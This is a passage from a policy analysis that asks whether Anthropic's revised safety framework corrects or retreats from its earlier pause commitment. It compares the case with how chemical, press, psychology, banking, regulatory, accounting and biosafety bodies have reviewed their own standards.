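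Anthropic did pause a model release without the old promise. Amodei called the delay a significant concession, though the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the delay came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. Because Amodei presented the delay as a choice, outsiders have no rule to cite if he ends it early.

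The delay also complicates the argument for version 3.0. Even a company with close competitors can manage a six-week pause, so the danger of falling behind seems a better reason to limit the old promise than to remove it. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to pause for up to three months and then publish its reasons for resuming.

### Applying the tests

The five tests for telling a correction from a retreat give different results for different parts of version 3.0, and the promise to pause is the part that matters most.

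Anthropic has a good case for changing its thresholds, because it learned from experience that biology tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, and it published this finding. But uncertainty about a threshold does not justify dropping the response required when a model crosses it. In 2025, Anthropic responded to the same uncertainty by applying the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Its case for dropping the pause rests mainly on competition, which the company had foreseen in earlier versions of the policy and which, by its own account, had not yet forced the choice.

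Anthropic had warned early on that it might drop commitments other developers did not match. This helps it on the next test, whether it gave its reasons in advance, because the warning was more specific than the usual statement that a policy may evolve. The warning is not a full defence, however, because Anthropic acted on a forecast that the condition would be met.

The timing is harder to interpret. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to do the work of a junior researcher. That threshold probably did not drive the rewrite, because crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and it was already publishing such reports. The higher threshold, for dramatic acceleration of AI research, called for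 safeguards beyond ASL-3. If the reports from November are right, Anthropic met its revised version of that threshold about nine months after it dropped the promise. The two definitions differ, so we can't be sure the old rule would have applied by then, but it might well have delayed a model.

Version 3.0 does worst at replacing what it removed with an equivalent safeguard. The Risk Reports and the Roadmap give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but neither obliges Anthropic to stop. The remaining promises to delay do not cover a close race with careless competitors, where the old promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage and might have mattered most. Anthropic did promise to maintain or improve its existing protections against weapons.

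Anthropic has shown only a mixed willingness to tighten its policy. It gave the Trust real powers over external review, but the Trust cannot use them to delay a model. The delay in November was stricter than anything the company said its policy required, though no rule requires Anthropic to do the same again. Zhu's counts show that version 3.0 loosened far more commitments than it strengthened.

The new approach to thresholds therefore looks mostly like a correction. Dropping the unconditional promise to pause was a retreat, but Anthropic announced it openly, and it may still have been the right decision. That depends on whether pausing alone would have left the world less safe, which nobody has tested for a pause of more than a few weeks. The public record also doesn't show what Anthropic's leaders expected in February 2026. If their internal forecasts had models reaching the higher threshold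 within the year, they removed the promise knowing it would soon apply. The company's claim to have acted early and on principle is much more believable if the forecasts put that several years away.

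## How have industries and professions reviewed their own standards?

Outsiders cannot yet measure whether a revised AI safety framework makes models safer. Other industries have a longer record of reviewing their own standards. In one case, the American chemical industry's voluntary code, economists could measure the results because plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government. The British press, American psychologists and Australian banks have also reviewed codes that they wrote for themselves.

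### Responsible Care and its first decade

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council), the main American trade body, responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

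The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme consisted of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes required companies to have certain procedures but let each company set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could have met it with a very small reduction.

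Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's board, all chemical executives, could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had not done so by 2000. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The board also had reason to be cautious because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

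Campaigners found early signs of poor compliance. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those, about nineteen plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association added a voluntary peer review, in which people from other chemical companies looked at a member's management but did not audit its compliance. When the campaigners repeated their survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

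### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members across 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the amount that a company could spill before the law required emergency action. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry:

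Relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A company improves on this measure when its plants become cleaner relative to similar plants elsewhere. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the rest of the industry sped up while members continued at about their old pace. Without the comparison, the programme would have looked like a success, because the industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period.

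The companies that joined were also dirtier than their competitors to begin with. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave such companies a kind of insurance, since they could point to the programme if something went wrong. But members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This second test depended on companies that joined or left during those years, and there were few of them.

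Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from the effect of the kind of company that joined it. A draft of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method with the example of Dow Chemical. If Dow comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper for the whole company. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers used such differences to estimate how membership affected plants that had not, in effect, chosen it. The method fails if what Dow learns in New Jersey also makes the Louisiana plant cleaner, so they ran statistical checks for this.

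They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. The exact figure deserves some caution because the draft, which used a somewhat different sample and measure, found no effect on average in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7 to 9% in several. But neither the draft nor the published article found that members had cleaned up faster on average, which the code had promised they would.

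The programme may have done better on safety. Li and colleagues report that a companion study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found fewer accidents at members' plants between 1988 and 2001. In Li and colleagues' own data, which begin in 1995, members no longer had this advantage. Perhaps only the early members took the code seriously, or perhaps the rest of the industry had caught up.

### Outside certification

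In 2002 the American Chemistry Council's board tightened the rules of its Responsible Care programme by voting to make certification by outside auditors compulsory. The vote followed a self-review by a task force led by the chief executive of Arch Chemicals, a member company (Bulk Transporter, *ACC board votes to enhance Responsible Care*, 2002). One aim of the review was to increase the programme's business value to members.

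Debra Phillips, who managed the programme for the association, gives several reasons for the change. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and the programme had so little outside support that people were calling for independent oversight. The law had also come to require much of what the programme did. In 1988, 87% of the programme's requirements went beyond the law, but by 2002 only 25% did, so the standard had lost most of its force without the association needing to delete anything.

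Andrew King claims that his research with Lenox deserves some of the credit. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that the industry first resisted their findings and then responded constructively, and he cites a federal report that says the research played a direct part. Phillips does not mention the study, though the timing is consistent with King's account.

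Members argued fiercely about certification, complaining that it would be expensive during a downturn, that it would replace ethics with paperwork, and that nobody had shown that such systems improved performance. Later studies support the last objection. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification, which became mandatory in 2005, had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents.

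These results do not rule out a small benefit. The 2014 draft of the accident study had only 150 accidents in nearly 22,000 plant-years, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. Some companies may also have improved before 2005 to prepare for their first audit. However, the draft cited a working paper in which certification had cut pollution substantially, a finding that the published article by Vidovic and colleagues does not support.

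The most likely explanation for the disappointing results is that auditors certify only that a company's management system conforms to a specification, which the association itself writes. An auditor can object if a plant has no procedure for reducing waste, but a plant with an excellent procedure can still set itself an easy target. The association has nevertheless kept the model, and in February 2026 it announced that its Canadian counterpart would make the same certification the only route for Canadian companies (American Chemistry Council, 2026).

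### The British press code

British newspaper editors have written their own code of practice since 1990, when the press set up the Press Complaints Commission after a government committee on privacy criticised the industry. Lord Justice Leveson observed that the separate committee that revised the code consisted entirely of serving editors. Inforrm's *The Editors' Code Committee and the Leveson Recommendations* (2014) quotes him and accuses newspapers of a long record of evading their own deficiencies.

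The Editors' Code of Practice Committee did revise its code, sometimes heavily. Its *About us* page describes a major rewrite in 1997, after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. But in 2011 the public learned that News of the World journalists had hacked a murdered schoolgirl's voicemail, and the government appointed Leveson to investigate the press.

Leveson found that the failure was in compliance with the press's code and its enforcement, which he called "inadequate and intermittent". He did not find the code itself especially weak. The inquiry noted that people inside and outside the industry thought it a good code, although it was sometimes unclear when its rules applied. In the inquiry's summary, *An inquiry into the culture, practices and ethics of the press*, Leveson wrote that parts of the press had acted as if the code did not exist. Even a perfect review of the code would not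 have solved the problem, because the editors already had rules against much of what their reporters were doing.

Leveson recommended a new regulator with a board independent of the press. Editors could advise on the code, but the board would be responsible for it. He could not impose this. The government set up a system under a royal charter, in which an official panel decides whether a press regulator meets Leveson's criteria. The panel has recognised one, IMPRESS, whose members are mostly small publishers. Most large newspapers instead joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in September 2014 and has not applied for recognition.

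The editors kept their committee and code but gave up some seats. In December 2012 they agreed to replace three editors with independent lay members and to make the regulator's chairman and director full members, according to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *History of the Code*. The committee now has ten editors, three lay members, and IPSO's chairman and chief executive, according to IPSO's *Editors' Code of Practice Committee*. Editors can therefore outvote the other five members, and an editor still chairs the committee, at present Chris Evans of the Telegraph.

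The committee now publishes its minutes, so outsiders can at least follow its work more closely. Two of the three lay members missed the October 2025 meeting (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2025). This was only one meeting, but it shows that absences can sharply reduce a lay minority of three. The committee also consults the public every three years, which Wiggin's *Editors' Code of Practice* describes as a chance to consider whether any changes are needed.

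The Editors' Code of Practice Committee can still refuse outside requests. In 2018 it considered a report on the intimidation of people in public life from the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official advisory body, and replied by letter that the code did not need amending (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2018). The refusal may have been right, since newspapers have good reason to resist official advice on how to cover politicians. But outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the editors wanted to protect press freedom or to avoid a burdensome rule.

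It is much harder to tell whether British newspapers behave better now, because nobody has data on intrusive journalism comparable to the chemical industry's emissions data. Phone hacking on the old scale has stopped, but criminal trials, large damages payments and the closure of the News of the World are at least as likely to be the reason as the presence of three lay members on a committee.

### Psychologists and interrogation

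After the attacks of September 2001, psychologists advised American interrogators at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere. In 2005, press reports about this work forced the American Psychological Association (APA), the profession's main body in the United States, to consider whether the ethics code it writes for its members allowed the work.

The president of the American Psychological Association (APA) appointed a task force, which met for three days in June 2005. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies. In its report, the task force prohibited psychologists from taking part in torture, but concluded that they could ethically advise on national security interrogations. The APA argued that psychologists' presence would help keep interrogations safe. Its board adopted the report within days under emergency powers, without a vote by the larger governing council.

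The task force needed somebody who understood military interrogation. The military psychologists had the most relevant experience, but they also had the most to lose from a ban. The APA gave them most of the votes, although it could have had them give evidence to a panel with no stake in the answer instead.

Members of the American Psychological Association (APA) forced the first real change in 2008. They petitioned for a referendum, and about 59% of those voting chose to bar psychologists from sites that held prisoners outside international law, unless they worked for the prisoners or for an independent human rights group. The APA did not rescind the task force's report until 2013. In 2014 a book by the journalist James Risen alleged that APA officials had cooperated improperly with the government, and the board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate.

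In his July 2015 report of more than 500 pages, Hoffman concluded that APA officials, chiefly the ethics director, had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines loose, so that they would not restrict interrogators any more than the department's own rules did. The task force had only looked at the ethics of the work, but Hoffman examined emails and interviewed the people involved, so he could investigate how the task force had reached its view.

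Several of the people Hoffman criticised, including military psychologists, rejected his findings and sued for defamation. They argued that the military had already banned abusive interrogation in the relevant places by 2005, and that Hoffman had ignored or misread those rules. If so, guidelines that matched the military's rules were not necessarily loose, and the officials may have had respectable reasons for working together. This is a serious objection to the charge of collusion, but it does not affect the criticism of the process, because nobody disputes who sat on the task force or how quickly the board approved its report.

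Hoffman had no power to change the ethics rules, but a month later the APA's council banned psychologists from national security interrogations, with one vote against. The military then sharply reduced the role of psychologists at Guantánamo. In 2018 the council rejected a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees there. But the profession adopted its strictest rule after most of the conduct that prompted it had ended, as President Obama had ended the CIA's interrogation programme in January 2009.

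### The Australian banking code

The Australian Banking Association (formerly the Australian Bankers' Association) owns a code that sets out how its members treat individuals and small businesses. Banks write it into their contracts, so customers can enforce it. The association regularly hires an independent reviewer and decides which of the reviewer's recommendations to adopt.

In 2016, amid scandals over financial advice and insurance, the association brought forward the next review of its code. Politicians were already calling for a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and testimony. The reviewer, Phil Khoury, made 99 recommendations in early 2017. The association accepted most of them, rewrote the code in plainer language and submitted it to the financial regulator for approval. Earlier versions did not have the regulator's approval.

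The banks resisted more strongly over which businesses the code should protect. Kate Carnell, the government's small business ombudsman, had called in 2016 for protections to cover loans of up to A$5 million. The banks chose to cover only businesses with total debts below A$3 million, and argued that a higher limit could make credit scarcer. This could have been an honest disagreement about lending, but the lower limit also excluded the larger loans, on which the extra protections would have cost the banks most.

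The royal commission began in December 2017 under Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, and heard that banks had charged fees to dead customers and for services they never provided. In his February 2019 report, Hayne recommended several changes to the code, and the association made most of them within about a year. Banks could no longer charge dishonour fees on basic accounts, for example, or default interest on farm loans during a drought. Hayne also recommended the A$5 million limit for small businesses, but the banks kept the limit at A$3 million while they commissioned more reviews. They raised it to A$5 million in the version of the code that took effect in February 2025, more than eight years after Carnell proposed it.

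Hayne also wanted some promises in industry codes to be directly enforceable by law, and Parliament passed legislation in 2020 to allow this. It is difficult to credit the code with later improvements in the banks' conduct, because the banks also faced new laws, large penalties and a regulator that had become much more willing to sue.

### Comparing the cases

| Review | Who decided on the text | Who else could force a change | Main change in the text | Change in practice |
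|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 2002 | Board of chemical executives | Nobody, short of new legislation | Compulsory outside certification | No measurable effect on emissions or accidents |
| Press code, 2012–14 | Committee of editors | Nobody, short of new legislation | Few changes; lay members joined the committee | Unclear |
| APA task force, 2005 | APA board | Members, by referendum | Permission to advise interrogators | Existing work continued |
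| Hoffman review, 2015 | APA council | Members, by referendum | Ban on national security interrogations | A smaller role at Guantánamo |
| Banking code, 2017–20 | Bankers' association | Parliament; the regulator could also refuse approval | More protection for customers; small business limit unchanged | Hard to separate from new laws and penalties |

An independent reviewer made the findings harder to ignore, but the organisation still decided what to do with them. Khoury and Hoffman were both outsiders hired by the organisations they examined, and neither could change the code himself. The APA's council acted on Hoffman's report almost unanimously, partly because it could blame a handful of officials and adopt a ban that had little effect on most members, since few psychologists work in interrogation. By contrast, new rules on small-business lending would affect every bank.

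Stricter standards also often failed to change conduct. The chemical industry adopted the most substantial reform of the four, but it had no measurable effect, and British reporters were breaking a code that was already good. In both cases the organisation reviewed something close to the problem rather than the problem itself. Chemical companies, for instance, could have committed to specific cuts in emissions and let auditors check them.

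Unlike the AI safety frameworks, none of the later reviews openly weakened a rule. This may be partly because the public was angry with all four groups at the time, which would have made loosening a rule very difficult. The 2005 task force worked under less pressure and gave the more permissive answer. The groups also had other ways to avoid a burden, such as refusing a recommendation or leaving targets vague, which don't appear as weakenings in a comparison of two versions of a text.

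### Reviews that never became scandals

These cases probably make self-review look worse than it is, because newspapers report self-reviews that end in a public inquiry, while almost nobody writes about a committee that quietly fixes a bad rule. Suppose 20 out of 100 self-reviews fail, and the public hears about half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes. The public will know about ten failures and four successes, and will conclude that 71% of self-reviews fail rather than 20%.

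The choice of industries adds to the problem. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that such codes arise in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. These industries may be worse than others at regulating themselves, or they may have harder problems.

The studies of Responsible Care are less affected by this bias because they used data that plants had to report every year, whether or not anything went wrong. They would have shown a success if there had been one. This makes them the strongest evidence of the four, even though they cover a single industry.

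The association's 2002 decision is also the best example here of an industry tightening its own standard without a fresh scandal or another disaster like Bhopal. Its members voted for audits they expected to be costly and unpleasant. They were still under pressure, because critics were demanding independent oversight, academics had published embarrassing results, and the programme no longer impressed the people it was meant to reassure.

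Some organisations have tightened their rules in ordinary times, though in smaller ways. Canada's chemical association developed guiding principles in the 1970s, before the Bhopal accident, although it did not introduce the full programme to its members until 1986. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that some optional sustainability measures in Responsible Care have since become compulsory, and attributes this to growing interest from regulators, scientists and consumers. The British editors revised their code in 2025 to strengthen the protection of children, according to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026). None of these changes involved a sacrifice on the scale of holding back a profitable product, which the strictest AI safety commitments would require.

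## How have governments and formal standards bodies reviewed their own rules?

Governments and standards bodies often review rules on set dates, whether or not anything has gone wrong, but these reviews have seldom changed a rule unless somebody already wanted to change it. A fixed schedule looks like an obvious improvement because the industries and professions described above mostly acted under heavy criticism. OpenAI has adopted one for its frameworks.

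### Ten-year reviews in the United States

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 is meant to spare small businesses, local governments and non-profits from needless burdens. Under section 610, a federal agency must review a rule within ten years of issuing it if the rule has a "significant economic impact upon a substantial number of small entities". The agency considers whether the rule is still needed, what complaints people have made, how complex the rule is, whether it overlaps with other rules, and how much conditions have changed. The agency can then keep, amend or repeal the rule.

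The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) covers more than 1,300 reviews that nine agencies completed between 2001 and 2006, some required by law or presidential order and others voluntary. Mandatory reviews most often led to no change. The Agricultural Marketing Service completed eleven section 610 reviews, which are due within ten years of a rule's publication, and changed nothing. In nine of them, it explained that it had already amended the rules "numerous times" during that period.

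A review that changes nothing can be a sign that an agency keeps its rules up to date, or that nobody examined them closely. One agency relied entirely on public comments, received none, and concluded that its rule was fine. Small Business Administration officials said that they did no further analysis in their section 610 reviews if the public didn't comment. But people outside government told GAO that they rarely knew about agencies' reviews, so their silence was poor evidence that they were satisfied.

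Officials said that the reviews they chose to do led to action more often than the reviews they were required to do. In a December 2006 list of planned and completed changes to rules, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attributed 63 of its 64 changes to its own discretion. The comparison makes voluntary reviews look somewhat more productive than they were, because agencies often did not report those that left the rule unchanged.

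How a rule comes up for review also affects how likely the review is to change it. Suppose an agency has 100 rules, of which ten need changing. Companies complain about twelve rules, including eight of those ten. If the agency reviews those twelve, it changes eight, or 67%. A scheduled review of the other 88 finds only two that need changing, or about 2%. The agency might never have found those two without the scheduled review, even though the low rate makes it look like a waste of time. Those two may also be more dangerous, since companies have little reason to complain about a rule that is too lax.

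This is the best argument for a schedule, but a schedule works only if the agency examines each rule seriously. Agencies told GAO that they lacked the time and staff to do so, and officials from several agencies said they cut reviews first when money ran short. The federal mine safety agency had been looking for a contractor to help it decide which rules to review first. After fatal mining accidents in 2006, Congress passed a new safety law, and the agency abandoned the search so that its staff could write the rules the law required.

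Agencies can also avoid section 610 altogether, because they decide for themselves which rules have a "significant impact" on small entities, a phrase Congress never defined. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2025) found that agencies had certified 73% of a sample of recent rules as having no such impact. American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews*, a critical analysis from a policy institute, counts 2,551 rules on the government's active list, of which 219 are marked as having a significant impact. It adds that the law has no penalty for skipping a review, and that a search found no court challenge on section 610 grounds.

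Many of the exempt rules probably do have little effect on small businesses. But finding a significant impact creates more work for the agency ten years later, so it has a reason to find none in doubtful cases.

### When agencies had to list reforms

In 2011 and 2012 President Obama ordered executive agencies to plan reviews of their existing rules. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014) covers 22 executive agencies, which had planned 665 reviews and finished 246 by the end of August 2013. The agencies amended regulations after 225 of the finished reviews, took some other action after 18, and took no further action after three.

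| Reviews | How the agency came to review the rule | Completed | Led to amended rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural Marketing Service, section 610, 2001–06 | Ten-year deadline | 11 | 0 |
| Small Business Administration, section 610, 2001–06 | Ten-year deadline | 4 | 0 |
| Labor Department's employee benefits agency, section 610, 2001–06 | Ten-year deadline | 4 | 0 |
| 22 executive agencies, 2011–13 | Agency's own list of planned reforms | 246 | 225 |
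| Two independent agencies, 2011–13 | Agency's own review plan | 38 | 38 |

The executive agencies' reviews were also mandatory, so compulsion alone cannot explain why the earlier reviews changed so little. The difference is probably that the White House budget office told agencies to identify specific reforms, particularly ones that would reduce burdens on the public, and to set deadlines for them. An agency that lists a reform in this way has already more or less decided to make it. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, reviewed its rule on announcing seized property and moved the notices from newspapers to a government website. In 44 cases the agency was responding to a change in the law.

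Reviews that are required to cut burdens tend to lead to cuts. Mandatory reviews usually change little, but GAO had already found one exception at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Congress had told financial regulators to look every ten years for rules that were outdated or unduly burdensome. The FDIC made at least four changes as a result, and together with the other regulators it sent Congress more than 180 proposals to ease regulatory burdens.

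It is mostly unknown whether these were corrections or retreats. In 2012 the health department removed a package of requirements for hospitals, including special training for non-doctors who give blood transfusions. It expected savings of more than $5 billion over five years. The training may have been redundant, since hospitals have their own reasons to train staff properly, but GAO did not check whether agencies achieved the results they predicted. Agencies estimated savings for only 38 of the 246 reviews, and many did not explain their methods well enough for a reader to total the savings.

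Some agencies do seem to get results from a routine schedule. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two independent agencies in the table, reviews each of its rules about every ten years, or sooner when the market changes. All six reviews it completed in this period led to changes. The study *Regulatory Policy* finds that the federal road safety agency apparently has the best record of analysing its own rules, and that the EPA rarely does so. The road safety agency has the unusual advantage of police crash reports, which give it a regular measure of results. Officials at other agencies told GAO in 2007 that they often had no data from before a rule took effect, so they could not tell what it had achieved.

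The Mercatus Center, a policy institute that favours lighter regulation, argues in *How Well Do Federal Regulations Actually Work?* that an agency that writes and manages a rule can hardly review it impartially. It suggests that Congress could assign reviews to a separate, nonpartisan office.

### Accounting standards

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for American companies, and the Financial Accounting Foundation oversees it. Around 2010 the foundation began using its own staff to conduct post-implementation reviews of older standards. The Financial Accounting Foundation (2012) described the process as independent of standard-setting because the reviewers reported to its trustees. However, it drew those reviewers from the standards boards' staff, so they were examining the work of close colleagues.

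The Financial Accounting Foundation's first review covered a rule on uncertain income taxes, and FASB did not plan to overhaul the rule in response (Accounting Today, *FASB Doesn't Plan Overhaul of FIN 48 Income Tax Uncertainty Standard*). The foundation had completed fourteen reviews by May 2020, when it handed responsibility for them to FASB and to the board that sets standards for state and local government. According to Accounting Today's *Post-implementation review process overhauled for accounting standards*, the foundation wanted to avoid duplicated research and make the process more transparent. A committee of its trustees still examines each final report. The foundation's chair said the change would make reviews more efficient without compromising their integrity.

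In 2016, FASB required companies to put most leases, such as those on shops and aircraft, on their balance sheets. Bramwell's *FASB Says Certain Costs of Leases Standard Were Significantly Higher Than Expected* (2025) reports that FASB later reviewed the standard and concluded that it had met its overall objective, but that companies' costs were well above what the board had predicted. WICPA's *FASB reviews decade of lease standards* (2025) reports that the board's staff sought the views of more than 1,000 people and organisations, and put the average cost of adopting the standard at about $450,000 per company.

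A board that reviews its own standard can therefore admit a mistake, though this was probably the easiest kind to admit. Companies could measure their costs and had good reason to complain about them. FASB would have found it harder to conclude that the standard was no use to investors, because they are its intended beneficiaries and their gains are difficult to measure.

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards most other large economies use, runs its own reviews of them. IASB's *Post-implementation reviews* says the board first asks whether the standard is working as intended overall, and answers no only if it finds "fatal flaws" in the standard's core objectives or principles. The board then asks whether there are narrower problems in applying the standard. For each problem, it considers how serious and widespread the problem is, whether the board can fix it,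 and whether a fix would be worth the disruption. The board deals with high-priority matters as soon as possible and adds medium-priority ones to its list of future projects. Low-priority matters wait for the next public consultation on the board's work, held every five years.

| Standard | Review ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating segments (IFRS 8) | 2013 | The board proposed amendments, then ended the project in 2019 |
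| Business combinations (IFRS 3) | 2015 | The board revised the definition of a business in 2018 |
| Group accounts and joint ventures (IFRS 10, 11 and 12) | 2022 | Working as intended; five low-priority matters |
| Revenue (IFRS 15) | 2024 | Working as intended; a few questions left for the next consultation |
| Leases (IFRS 16) | Main decisions in July 2026 | Working as intended; the board will explore ways to reduce costs |

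Because the bar for failure is so high, a standard will nearly always pass on the first question. All twelve IASB members agreed that the leases standard was working as intended (IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 16 Leases*), but they had also observed that companies' continuing costs were higher than anticipated (Forvis Mazars' *Post-implementation review of IFRS 16*). The IASB and FASB developed their leases standards together, and their reviews reached much the same mixed verdict. That makes it more likely that the costs were too high, though the boards heard from many of the same kinds of company.

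The IASB waits until a standard has been in use for at least 24 months before reviewing it, and companies' accounts for that period usually take another six to twelve months to appear. If it waits much longer, companies may become so used to the standard that they resist improvements. An AI developer faces the same choice about when to review, but under much greater time pressure, because its models may be several generations newer by the time it has three years of evidence.

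The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical standards, including some on the management of AI systems. At least every five years, the national bodies that take part in the relevant committee vote to confirm a standard unchanged, revise it or withdraw it. The committee normally follows the majority, and a standard must be in use in at least five countries to avoid withdrawal.

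This means every standard gets reviewed, but a national body can vote to confirm one without investigating how well it works. ISO is stricter with its Publicly Available Specifications, which it issues quickly to meet an urgent need. Each lasts three years, and ISO can extend it once, for up to three more. After that, ISO must turn it into another kind of standard or withdraw it. An expiry date gives the author a much stronger reason to do the review, since the text lapses if nobody acts. But it would be risky for a safety rule, because a developer could get rid of the rule by delaying the review.

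### Approved Document B and the Grenfell fire

The British government's failure to revise Approved Document B, its fire-safety guidance for England, is the most serious case of a missed review. The document explains how builders can meet the fire-safety requirements of the building regulations. The department responsible for housing writes it, and its minister could issue a new edition without a vote in Parliament.

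In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people. In March 2013 the coroner, Frances Kirkham, asked the Department for Communities and Local Government to review Approved Document B, its guidance on fire safety in buildings. She wanted it to explain clearly how fire spreads over outer walls, in language non-specialists could follow. Eric Pickles, the department's minister, replied in May that it expected to publish a new edition in 2016 or 2017. It had not done so by 14 June 2017, when a fire spread over the cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people.

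The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. It found that aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the type later used on Grenfell Tower, had burned violently in a large test in 2001. The government kept the results confidential and did not tighten its guidance. By 2016, the inquiry found, the department responsible for the guidance was well aware of the risks of combustible cladding on tall buildings but had failed to act.

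The inquiry put much of the blame on the government's campaign to cut regulation, which it said dominated the department's thinking so much that the department delayed or disregarded even matters of life and death. Pickles told the inquiry that the campaign had not covered the building regulations. The inquiry rejected this because his own officials and documents from the time contradicted him. It also found that the department was badly run and had left a relatively junior official in charge of the guidance without enough supervision.

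In 2014, people from the cladding industry warned that builders were misreading the guidance on panels of this kind. The official agreed to a short published clarification, which would have helped, but it never appeared.

A new edition might not have saved the tower. The refurbishment finished in 2016, so an edition published on the department's own timetable would have come too late to affect the choice of cladding, though a prompt revision in 2013 or 2014 could have affected it. But the inquiry also found that manufacturers had deliberately misled the market about how their products performed in fires, and that the firms working on the tower had been careless about safety. Clearer guidance would have left less room for this deception and carelessness.

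The department had the legal power to act, the evidence, and a request from a public official that it had to answer by a set date, but it had no one with authority who wanted a stricter rule and would suffer if none appeared. The government could have banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise blocks of flats at any time after the 2001 test, but did so only in December 2018.

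The department left in place guidance that was already too lax. Because it did not loosen the guidance, a count of weakened commitments like Zhu's would not have included this failure.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

People often cite American rules on genetic engineering as a success for self-review. In the early 1970s scientists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, usually into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some worried that an altered bacterium could escape and spread cancer or a new disease. After a voluntary pause and a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

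The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including those that used DNA from the most dangerous germs or released altered organisms into the environment. Scientists could do other experiments at one of four levels of physical containment, the strictest being a sealed laboratory like those used for deadly viruses. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. An institution that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding. Private companies followed the rules voluntarily.

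The NIH then relaxed the guidelines in stages. It lowered many containment requirements in a revision that took effect in January 1979, lowered them further for most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* in 1980, and removed most of the remaining prohibitions in 1982. The NIH's director made the decisions, with advice from a committee that at first consisted almost entirely of scientists.

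The NIH had clear incentives to loosen its rules. It existed to promote medical research, its advisers came from the field that the guidelines restricted, and European laboratories were competing with American ones. By the late 1970s, companies also hoped to use the technique to make insulin and other drugs. So the five tests for telling a correction from a retreat are worth applying here.

The new evidence was fairly good. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the laboratory strain could not realistically be turned into a germ that caused epidemics. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss, who had been among the more cautious scientists and had bred one of the weakened strains, reached the same conclusion after years of work with it. The NIH also tested the risk directly by inserting the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria in a maximum-containment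 laboratory and giving them to mice. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected, and the virus's DNA was far less dangerous inside the bacteria than the virus was on its own.

Critics replied that the tests covered one virus and one strain of bacteria, and that some purified forms of the combined DNA did infect mice when injected. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that the Falmouth meeting concentrated on the least likely danger, an epidemic, and gave too little weight to others, such as harm to individual laboratory workers. She attributes much of the speed of the consensus to scientific and commercial competition. Both explanations could be right, because people with an interest in a conclusion may look harder for evidence and still find sound evidence.

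The NIH does well at giving its reasons in advance. The scientists at Asilomar had set stricter precautions for the experiments whose risks they understood least, and expected to adjust them as they learned more. Risk assessments over the next few years addressed those doubts. The timing of the NIH's review is more suspicious, because the rules were delaying research that many laboratories urgently wanted to do.

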